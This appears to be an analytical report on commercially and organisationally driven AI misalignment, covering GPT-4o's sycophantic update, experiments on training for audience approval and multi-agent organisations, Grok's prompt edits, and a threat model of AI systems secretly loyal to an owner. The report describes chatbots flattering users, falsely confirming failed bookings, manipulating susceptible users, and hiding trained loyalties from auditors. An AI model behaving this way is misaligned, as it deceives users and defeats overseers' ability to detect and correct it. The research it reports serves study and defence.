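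OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use could accompany harm. In autumn 2024 its researchers worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to survey more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and follow 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may spend more time with a chatbot, so this does not show that ChatGPT harmed them, but it does make time spent with ChatGPT a poor sign that it is helping.

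OpenAI continued to pursue usage goals after the rollback. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, according to four employees, and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Neither goal shows that a similar target shaped the training of the April update.

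### What the lawsuits allege

The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had been talking to ChatGPT about suicide. He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before HH's release, so the update can't have contributed. His parents' lawsuit is about GPT-4o more generally and how OpenAI tested and safeguarded it.

Several of the most serious claims about testing concern the first release of GPT-4o in May 2024, eleven months before the sycophantic update. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing into a week. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the Raine family, told TIME that OpenAI did this to beat Google's Gemini. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. If true, these claims would show that competition cut into oversight of that release.

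In early 2026 a California judge combined about a dozen of the lawsuits in San Francisco. The motion to combine them described eight cases, five of which concerned deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of a "sycophantic design". National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", which could matter a great deal because product liability law traditionally covers products but not services.

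In April 2026, a federal judge also let a separate case continue over a man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that the judge ruled on whether the case could run alongside a related one in state court. The judge did not decide whether the claims were true.

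In June 2026, Florida accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Eight more states sued the company on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and make users dependent.

These are allegations, but the investigations could produce better evidence than outsiders have now. In June a coalition of states demanded documents on user engagement and retention, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). The documents might show why OpenAI's engineers added the thumbs signal and whether they expected it to bring people back.

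### New release rules and the end of GPT-4o

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality as a reason to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on testers' impressions even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain versions early, to explain even small updates publicly, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training.

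GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating than earlier models and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation. Because these results concern only the finished model, they do not show whether a tester's unease can now stop a release that has good metrics.

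OpenAI had meant GPT-5 to replace GPT-4o, but so many users objected that it quickly restored the old model for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. People briefed on the decision gave the *Journal* another reason, that the company had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) confirms that the model stayed available to outside developers.

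More than 20,000 people signed petitions over GPT-4o's retirement. One user, Brandon Estrella, told the *Journal* that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Some users wanted exactly what it did, others suffered from it, and some may have enjoyed conversations that they later wished they had not had, so the model was not simply aligned with OpenAI and misaligned with its users. The newsletter jasmi.news makes a similar point about the April update, describing the misalignment as a gap between what people say they want from AI and the answers they reward with a thumbs-up.

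She also argues that the problem was not in the model, because OpenAI was able to make it less flattering once it chose to. But OpenAI's weighting of the signals was a technical error, and it may also have resulted from the company's product goals.

### Commercial pressure or faulty training?

A commercial explanation of the update has to link OpenAI's wish for growth to the flattery and then to the release, and the evidence for these links is uneven.

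| Step | Evidence | How well documented |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI wanted growth, so it measured how often users returned | Turley's interview and Wong's statement | Well, by people speaking on the record |
| The wish for more usage led engineers to add the thumbs signal | OpenAI says it wanted to make better use of feedback and does not mention usage as a reason | Inferred |
| The new mix of signals made the model more sycophantic | OpenAI's own diagnosis, which employees' accounts support | Fairly well, but without a published experiment that separates the changes |
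| Good user metrics led managers to release it | OpenAI's admission, plus four employees on return rates | Well for users' approval, less well for return rates |

Sycophancy can be explained technically without the first two steps. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In data where people had compared answers, they were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Any organisation that trains on human approval risks this fault, even if it sells nothing.

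Their findings do not explain why GPT-4o became so much more sycophantic in one update, because OpenAI had trained earlier versions on human judgements too. The new mix of training signals is a better explanation. Its purpose may have been commercial, but a charity that wanted to serve its users well could also have decided to train on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The rollback doesn't show which change caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI removed all the changes at once. A controlled experiment could at least show how much training on user approval affects sycophancy.

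The case for commercial influence is stronger for the decision to release the update. The product team judged success partly by whether people came back, and managers trusted favourable user data over their specialists' doubts. But HH had also won on users' stated preferences, so OpenAI might have released it without looking at return rates. Competition also doesn't prevent a company from testing for sycophancy. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had developed a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

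Commercial pressure probably did most to prolong the fault. OpenAI had technical reasons to fall back on GG in April, but it brought GPT-4o back for subscribers in August in response to customers. People involved in training the model told the *Journal* that OpenAI credited it with big jumps in daily users. In late October Altman said publicly that GPT-4o was harming some people and that paying adults would keep access to it for the time being. OpenAI was therefore selling access to a model that its chief executive had said was harming some users, though he could defend this as respect for adults' choices.

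## Experiments on competition, approval and organisation

OpenAI's rollback could not show how much of ChatGPT's flattery came from users' ratings. In an experiment, researchers can start with one model, vary how they train or use it, and compare the results. They have done this to study the effects of pressure to win an audience, ratings from easily swayed users, and the division of a job among several AI agents. In most of these experiments, AI models also simulate the customers and judge the results.

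### Training to win customers, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences and then measured how often the models misled them. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition in which everyone ends up sacrificing something they value. The models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, are small enough to train on a single graphics processor.

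In the sales setting, a model read the description of an electronic product on Amazon and wrote two pitches for it. Twenty simulated customers read both pitches and each chose one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all the customers, using a short biography for each. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. They used the same method for campaign statements by real candidates and for social media posts about news articles. In every setting, they instructed the model to be persuasive but stay faithful to its source.

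After training, each model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items. A model that had not improved would win half the time. GPT-4o checked the messages for deception, defined as misleading claims in the sales pitches and as figures missing from the source in the other two settings.

| Setting | Model | Win rate above 50% (points) | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
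|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.1 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Sales | Llama | 6.3 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 2.4 | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.2 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 5.4 | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.8 | 7.8% | 6.6% |

Success and deception did not always rise together. Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased by more than half, but it won almost no extra customers. Llama won more likes on social media while inventing fewer figures. Some of the changes were also tiny. Qwen made only about five more misleading pitches in 1,024. Three checks of the untrained Llama found that between 1.8 and 2.5 per cent of its pitches were misleading, so the rise from 2.3 to 2.4 per cent after training could easily be noise.

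The abstract makes the trade-off look tidier by pairing some results from different models. Its 6.3 per cent increase in sales and 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing come from two versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points became only 5.7 per cent more deceptive. The 14 per cent rise came from the version that El and Zou had also trained to predict customers' comments. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in invented figures. The social media figures both come from the version of Qwen that El and Zou also trained on the audience's comments. It gained 7.5 points, and its rate of invented figures nearly tripled, to 4.8 per cent. One of its posts about a bombing in Quetta gave the death toll as 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78.

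El and Zou also count populist language, such as promises to "fight for the people", as misalignment, arguing that it oversimplifies politics and erodes trust in institutions. The share of campaign statements containing such language rose from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 24 per cent for Llama. But a candidate may want to sound populist, and the instructions didn't forbid it, so it is unclear whose wishes the models failed to follow.

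El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers and voters described by age, sex, income and similar details instead of a biography. The models' win rates rose at least as much on average, and misleading pitches and populist language still increased. Invented figures in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of dangerous behaviour fell slightly. Some of the harm therefore depended on how the researchers described the audience.

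El and Zou's experiment also tests competition less directly than the paper's title implies. It tests what happens when a model learns from an audience's approval, which is one way competition could affect a model. In training, both pitches came from the same model, so it never had to respond to a rival that was improving too. A monopolist that wanted to sell more could use the same procedure.

### Training on users' ratings

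Five months before OpenAI's update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) described experiments that trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings. Companies have commercial reasons to train on real users' ratings. Users provide them for free, while companies have to pay hired raters, and a chatbot that satisfies its users may attract more use.

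Most of the experiments started with Llama-3-8B, which already had safety training. Another copy of the model usually played the users and scored the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the cycle with new conversations. The simulated users asked for help with harmful habits, advice on risky choices, political opinions, or flight and restaurant bookings.

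Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, and users gave poor ratings when the chatbot told them so. They couldn't see the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked whether she could take medicine from work to sell. The chatbot called this "a temporary loan" and praised her for being proactive.

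At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore split the users in the conversations about harmful habits into two groups. Susceptible users, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rated it highly when it encouraged their habits. The others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly.

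A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that, compared with sound advice, encouragement gains 3 points from a susceptible user and loses 5 from anyone else. If p is the chance that a particular user is susceptible, encouragement changes the average rating by

3 × p − 5 × (1 − p)

With p at 2 per cent, this is a loss of 4.84 points, so a chatbot that couldn't tell users apart would score highest by giving everyone sound advice. Encouragement scores higher once p passes 62.5 per cent, and a revealing profile can raise p well above that.

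The chatbot can also use clues unrelated to character. In one version, the groups' profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to manipulate the users who liked red. In another, it had no profile and had to judge from the conversation alone. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of conversations with other users.

The same chatbot, in the same training run, treated the two groups differently according to what each rewarded. This is better evidence that the rewards caused the behaviour than El and Zou's comparison with an untrained model. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters. But Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some users susceptible, so we can't infer from their results how many real people would reward a chatbot for bad advice.

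One of the two remedies they tried was adding standard safety examples to the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which could lead a company to think it had fixed the problem. Even without this remedy, the tests were poor at detecting the problem. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the manipulative chatbot scored no worse than it had before training.

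The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions that Williams and colleagues tried was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from inventing confirmations, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this subtler tactic. Reading the chatbot's written reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either, because the chatbot usually justified harmful advice there as good for the user.

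Paid raters are harder to target because a chatbot usually knows nothing about them. But it can still learn to exploit their mistakes, as Wen and colleagues found with human evaluators working under time pressure.

Users' ratings probably played a part in OpenAI's April update, which later showed that the basic concern was realistic. Williams and colleagues had also warned that a chatbot's memory of each user could help it tailor harmful behaviour. But OpenAI described a general shift towards flattery, not a chatbot that singled out susceptible people, so the evidence for the most troubling result still comes from simulated users.

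### Single agents and AI organisations

Some companies now divide a job among several AI agents, each a language model with its own role. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a group follows its developer's rules as well as a single agent does. Five of the eight researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its Claude models.

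For ten of the 12 tasks, the agents acted as a consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns emailed one another. They answered imaginary clients, whose requests the researchers had modelled on real cases of corporate misconduct. A single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and simulated the team's discussion. The other two tasks were to write software that recommended news articles and software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

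In one consultancy task, a bank wanted to make more money from its loans and noted that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and minority communities. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 refused to help target them and proposed fairer products. The organisation of agents, running the same model, suggested finding postcodes with household incomes below $45,000, encouraging people there to refinance, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators.

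Seven AI models scored each proposal for business value and, separately, for how well it followed principles adapted from Anthropic's published rules for Claude. On average, the organisations scored higher than single agents for business value and 2.9 points lower for ethics on a seven-point scale. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned full marks for ethics, but the gap was still 2.3 points without the refusals. People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin, with only one person rating each. They too found the organisations' work less ethical, but the gap was smaller than in the AI models' scores.

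The organisations' advantage in business is less convincing because the judges were instructed to mark down proposals that switched to a different or more "ethical" problem. The single agent's fairer loans were therefore bound to lose marks. The organisation also gave the bank what it had asked for, so it was misaligned only with Anthropic's rules and the borrowers' likely wishes.

Transcripts suggest two reasons for the lower ethics scores. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, rarely considered the effects of the whole plan, much as the men on the conventional longwall kept to their own part of the cycle. When an agent objected, other agents ignored its emails and then stopped including it.

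In the news task, the agents also seem to have made a plain mistake. The client wanted as many views as possible but no more than 5 per cent misinformation. In one run, an agent wrote documentation that set the limit at 20 per cent, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher if they looked like misinformation. The finished program's recommendations were 88 per cent misinformation, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent's program. The agents reviewed each other's work, but they tended to run existing tests and approve it without checking whether it fitted with their own.

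Shen and colleagues varied the size, reporting lines and mix of roles across 90 consultancies and found only small effects. They therefore found no arrangement that worked for agents the way composite teams had worked for miners. They say in their introduction that simple review-based fixes failed to close the gap, but they report no results for those fixes.

The most important counter-evidence comes from the newer Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the difference in ethics score (0 to 1) between organisations and single agents.

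| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News recommendation | −0.14 | −0.14 |

A newer model almost removed the gap in two settings without any change to the organisation. In the news task, single agents and organisations both improved, but the gap stayed the same. The comparison can't show which part of Opus 4.5's training caused these changes.

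OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap, but this result is hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 scored badly for ethics even as a single agent, so its score had less room to fall in a group. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so their organisations did not function properly.

Großmann cites the study to argue that alignment "does not generally compose", meaning that systems that are each aligned may not be aligned as a group. The Opus 4.1 results support this. The Opus 4.5 results suggest that how much a group falls short depends on the model and the task, so division of labour alone does not explain the gap.

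### From simulations to companies

El and Zou tested whether their sales results carried over to people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by the original Llama and one by a trained version. Participants preferred the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 per cent, almost exactly the gain the simulation had predicted. El and Zou counted every judgement as independent, although 19 people judged each pair, so the result is less certain than it would be with 925 independent choices.

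This test shows that the trained model became more persuasive, but it doesn't show that people rewarded its lies. Nobody told the participants which claims were false, and they never received a product that didn't match its description. A real shop would have to deal with returns and bad reviews. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to punish invented claims. They add that simulated customers will become more realistic if people start using AI assistants to shop for them.

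Relying on AI judges is another weakness. For most kinds of misconduct, GPT-4o agreed with human judgements on 18 of 20 sampled messages. But only 1 or 2 per cent of sales pitches were misleading, so if GPT-4o wrongly flagged one honest pitch in a hundred, false alarms could be as common as real cases. A sample of 20 is too small to rule that out. These errors would make misleading pitches seem to increase only if training made honest pitches look more suspicious, perhaps by making them more boastful.

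It is also unclear what larger models would do. El and Zou used OpenAI's commercial service to train GPT-4o-mini on customers' choices, and its simulated sales improved by 8 points, but they report no deception rates for it. The service refused to train the model on election material, so a company's rules can block this kind of training, though El and Zou could still train for sales and social media.

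None of the three studies included managers who saw the test results and decided whether to release the system. The studies can help explain how a fault arises, but not why a company releases a system with that fault or leaves it unfixed. If a system invented a product feature, a careful firm might catch the false claim before any customer saw it, while a firm that profited from the claim might not check for it.

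Some results would count against a social explanation. El and Zou compared their trained models only with untrained ones, and further training of any kind can weaken a model's earlier safety training. They could train another copy for just as long on random pitches. If it became equally deceptive, the aim of pleasing customers would not explain the change. To test competition, they could vary the number of rival sellers. If a model became just as deceptive with no rivals as with ten, competition would not be the cause, though the aim of selling more still might be.

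Researchers could run a similar check on Shen and colleagues' results by giving one agent the same narrow tasks, one at a time, without showing it the whole job. If it did as badly as the organisation, the cause would be splitting up the work, not having several agents. The controls for El and Zou's study would need little computing time, since all their reported experiments together took about 75 hours on a single graphics chip.

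## Grok and the power of a single owner

Researchers changed the models in those experiments by training them, whereas Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, changed several times in 2025 because someone rewrote its instructions. Musk also owns X, the social network where anyone can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply, so the effects of a bad instruction soon appear across the site. xAI describes Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking".

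In February 2025 users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. He said Musk "was not involved at any point". xAI removed the line once users pointed it out.

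### Replies about South Africa, May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again. For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service's new name. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. She told the Associated Press that Grok kept making nearly identical points (Newsday, 2025). Chatbot answers usually vary, so she concluded that someone had written the response into Grok's instructions.

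Nearly two days after the change, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change broke its rules but did not say who had made it. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, Grok gave one social scientist text that it presented as the new instruction, but chatbots can invent such text.

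By then the replies had stopped and many had been deleted. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to prevent employees from changing them without review. It also promised to hire a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### Antisemitic posts, July 2025

In June Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. PBS reports that over the weekend of 4 July xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Late on 7 July a separate software update restored some instructions that xAI had withdrawn. The next day Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without encouragement from users. xAI suspended Grok's replies that evening.

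Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI apologised on 11 July and gave a fuller explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. xAI said its engineers had tested the instructions with different parts removed to find the lines that caused the posts. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and keep its reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok echo hate speech already in a thread. The company removed the old code and published a new prompt.

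A researcher interviewed for Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. xAI's tests suggest the opposite, but outsiders can't repeat them without the old code.

A Turkish court ordered a ban on Grok on 9 July over a different set of posts. According to Value the Markets' *Musk's AI company scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, prosecutors had asked for restrictions after Grok reportedly insulted President Erdogan and his late mother.

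### Searches for Musk's opinions

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on the day of the Turkish ruling. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering a controversial question. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that when the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations concerned Musk.

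In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports a similar result on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and demanded a one-word answer. Grok wrote in its displayed reasoning that it had no personal opinions, searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict, and answered "Israel". For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked who "one" should support, Grok ignored the word limit and compared the arguments in a table.

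Willison found nothing about Musk in the system prompt, which told Grok to look for sources representing all sides. He guessed that Grok could identify Musk as xAI's owner and consulted his views when someone asked for its opinion. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July and added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. According to The Decoder, xAI said that following Musk's views was not its policy and that it was working on a fix to the model itself.

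### Sexualised images, winter 2025–26

Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained a button that let users edit any picture on X. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*, a Romanian report based on Agence France-Presse, describes complaints that people were using the button to undress others in photographs without their consent.

The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). Google's Gemini model classed 81 per cent of these people as women and 2 per cent as 18 or younger, though software can misjudge ages. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000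 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

X held users responsible. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's warning that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The warning does not explain why X offered the button before Grok could reliably refuse such requests. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship.

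In early January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It can fine X £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases ask a court to block the site.

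Ofcom (2026) had not yet reached a decision when it gave an update in October. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported new restrictions on Grok and a Reuters finding that the chatbot had still been making such images. The Commission's investigation was still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect.

### Who can rewrite the instructions

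Everyone who uses the same version of Grok gets the same system prompt, so one edit can change all their conversations at once. Platformer contrasts this with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. To make it, Anthropic's researchers had to find the parts of the network that represented the bridge, then amplify them.

xAI used this power often. In the first half of July 2025 the instructions for one version of Grok or another changed at least five times, by the accounts of PBS, Engadget, Willison and The Decoder.

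| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 4–7 July | xAI adds the lines on media bias and "politically incorrect" claims |
| 7 July, 11 p.m. | A software update restores withdrawn instructions |
| 8 July | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line |
| 11 July | xAI tells Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly |
| 15 July | xAI allows "politically incorrect" answers again and tells Grok 4 not to rely on Musk's beliefs |

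Reporters at the *New York Times* tested the effect of such edits by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, under the prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July, changes to the prompt had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. A business version that runs without these prompts gave more neutral answers.

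This test is better evidence than a collection of screenshots, because the reporters could change the prompt without changing the user's question. Chance is unlikely to move so many answers in one direction, even though a chatbot may give different answers to the same question. The test also showed that the prompt had a limited effect, since Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

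xAI did have a review process, but it failed to stop the edits in February and May. In February an employee skipped the step of asking for confirmation, and in May someone got around the code review. The old instructions of July came back through a software update, and xAI did not say whether anyone had checked what it would do to the prompt. Nor did the promised monitoring prevent a long delay. xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July, but the update had been live for 16 hours before the company disabled Grok at about three in the afternoon.

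Better review would make it harder for a lone employee to change Grok, but would do much less to restrain an owner who can order the change himself.

### Whose misalignment?

The newsletter jasmi.news argues that in May Grok was aligned with Musk but not with the X users who were asking it innocuous questions. Users who asked about a baseball player's salary clearly did not want a reply about farm attacks, but Musk may not have wanted those replies either. Although he often posts similar claims about South Africa, a chatbot that raises them in a conversation about baseball makes them look absurd. According to Platformer, this all but guaranteed that the effort would backfire.

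The political shift in July fits the description better. Musk had complained when Grok answered that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. When the *Times* reporters used the prompt of 6 July, Grok instead associated the left with more violent incidents. Both claims can be true, since one concerns deaths and the other the number of incidents, but the new emphasis was closer to what Musk had asked for. On this point Grok had become better aligned with its owner and, if the *Times* is right about the overall slant, less aligned with users who had believed xAI's promise of neutrality. Critics can also judge Grok against that promise, which is a target xAI set for itself, as Großmann's rule requires.

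Grok's praise for Hitler served neither xAI nor its users. Musk said that xAI was fixing the problem, and the company apologised. With Grok's image-editing button, the conflict was between users and the people in their photographs. A man who asked Grok to undress a colleague in a photograph got what he wanted. The harm to the colleague was an externality, and a chatbot that followed its users' instructions more faithfully would have made it worse.

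### Accident or the owner's wishes?

xAI's explanation for May could be true. An employee may have acted alone, and the company did reverse the change quickly. Suspicion falls on Musk because the subject is one of his favourites and because the Trump administration had just brought a group of white South Africans to the United States as refugees. But the same facts would fit an employee who hoped to please him. In that case Musk's preferences would have shaped Grok without an order from him, and xAI would still be right to call the change unauthorised. Since the company never named the person or explained the motive, outsiders can't tell these possibilities apart.

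"Faulty code" only partly explains what happened in July. It accounts for the return of the old instructions, but someone at xAI had written them, including the line about offending people who are politically correct, and the company had already chosen to use them once. Musk's part in these choices is not documented. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) wrote at the time, in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, that it was unclear whether he was behind the changes. Still, his public complaints and the edits that followed make the influence of his views more likely here than in May.

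The technical explanation accounts for Grok 4's searches at least as well as Musk's power does. The prompt never mentioned Musk, and small differences in wording changed whether Grok looked him up. Musk's power may have mattered indirectly, because he posts often on a site that he owns and Grok can search. A chatbot with a little-known owner might have searched in the same way and found nothing.

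The image button differs from the earlier cases because its release was clearly deliberate. But we lack evidence of who approved it, what they knew about the risks, and whether Musk took part. The documents that the Commission ordered X to keep may contain some of this evidence.

### Hidden loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends the worry about owners to the seizure of a state. Anyone attempting a coup needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, so the coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems replace those people and obey one leader, that leader no longer needs their consent.

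That leader would usually have to be in charge of a government or an army already. But the report also describes how the head of an AI company could have a system trained to serve its customers normally while remaining secretly loyal to him. For example, military robots could pass every security test and then help him in a coup. If AI systems do most of the design work on later models, they could build the same loyalty into those models, and few people would be in a position to notice.

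Grok's failures support only the first steps of this argument, that a handful of people can redirect a widely used system and that a company's review can fail to stop them. They are not evidence that anyone can hide a loyalty for long. Users noticed the replies about South Africa within hours, and in February they could read the offending instruction themselves. A system prompt is a poor place to hide anything, since Grok would readily repeat its prompt to users who asked.

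Training could hide a loyalty better than a system prompt could, because it leaves no written instruction for users to find. The searches for Musk's views are a mild example of deference that nobody could have found by reading the prompt. Users discovered it because Grok 4 displayed its searches. In a product that displayed only the final answer, the same behaviour could have gone unnoticed for much longer. Public incidents include only the changes that someone noticed, so the lack of a known case of hidden loyalty is weak evidence that none exists.

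Still, deferring to an owner when answering questions is far from helping that owner stage a coup, which would require a system that could recognise the right moment, remain loyal through later training and hold real power, such as control of weapons. xAI could not even keep its chatbot's political answers consistent through July. More capable systems might be easier to control precisely, but that would help an honest owner as well as a dishonest one. The argument depends heavily on whether testers learn to find hidden loyalties before developers learn to make them reliable. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and buying systems for critical uses from several independent suppliers.

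### Limits on an owner

A published behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's rules for Claude, may limit an owner's freedom. The owner can still change the rules, but a public change invites questions. If the company secretly departs from the rules, employees and outsiders can compare the model's behaviour with the published version, whereas without written rules the company could claim that almost any answer was intended.

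Publishing a system prompt helps only if it matches the prompt in use. In February, Babuschkin defended open prompts by arguing that users should see what xAI asks Grok to do, and that openness was how they caught the bad line. But Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending politically correct people, which xAI blamed for the July posts, did not appear in the history of its published prompts. He suggested that the public copy should update automatically whenever xAI puts a new prompt into use. This would keep the published prompt accurate, but it would not show readers what the model had learned in training.

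Competition also limits an owner's power, because people who distrust Grok can use ChatGPT or Claude. The neutral business version suggests that xAI will leave out the slant for customers who would pay to avoid it. But some people on X want a chatbot that leans right, so competition may reward an owner for providing one. Competition also does little for the people in the edited photographs, who were not Grok's customers and could not protect themselves by switching to a rival.

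Those people depend on regulators. British law already requires a platform to update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists this among the duties Ofcom is examining. The duty binds the company whatever its owner thinks, unlike xAI's internal review. Enforcing it takes time, because Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let X respond before it can rule. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or should enforce the rules it already has. Ofcom's investigation and the new EU ban deal with illegal content and with tools that undress people in images, so xAI remains free to keep rewriting Grok's political instructions.

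## The workers who rate model answers

Engineers fit a reward model to a great many comparisons that raters make between answers, so it takes far more people to produce than a chatbot's system prompt, which one person can rewrite in a few minutes. No single rater has much influence on the reward model, but raters share time limits, pay rules and instructions, which can push thousands of their choices in the same direction.

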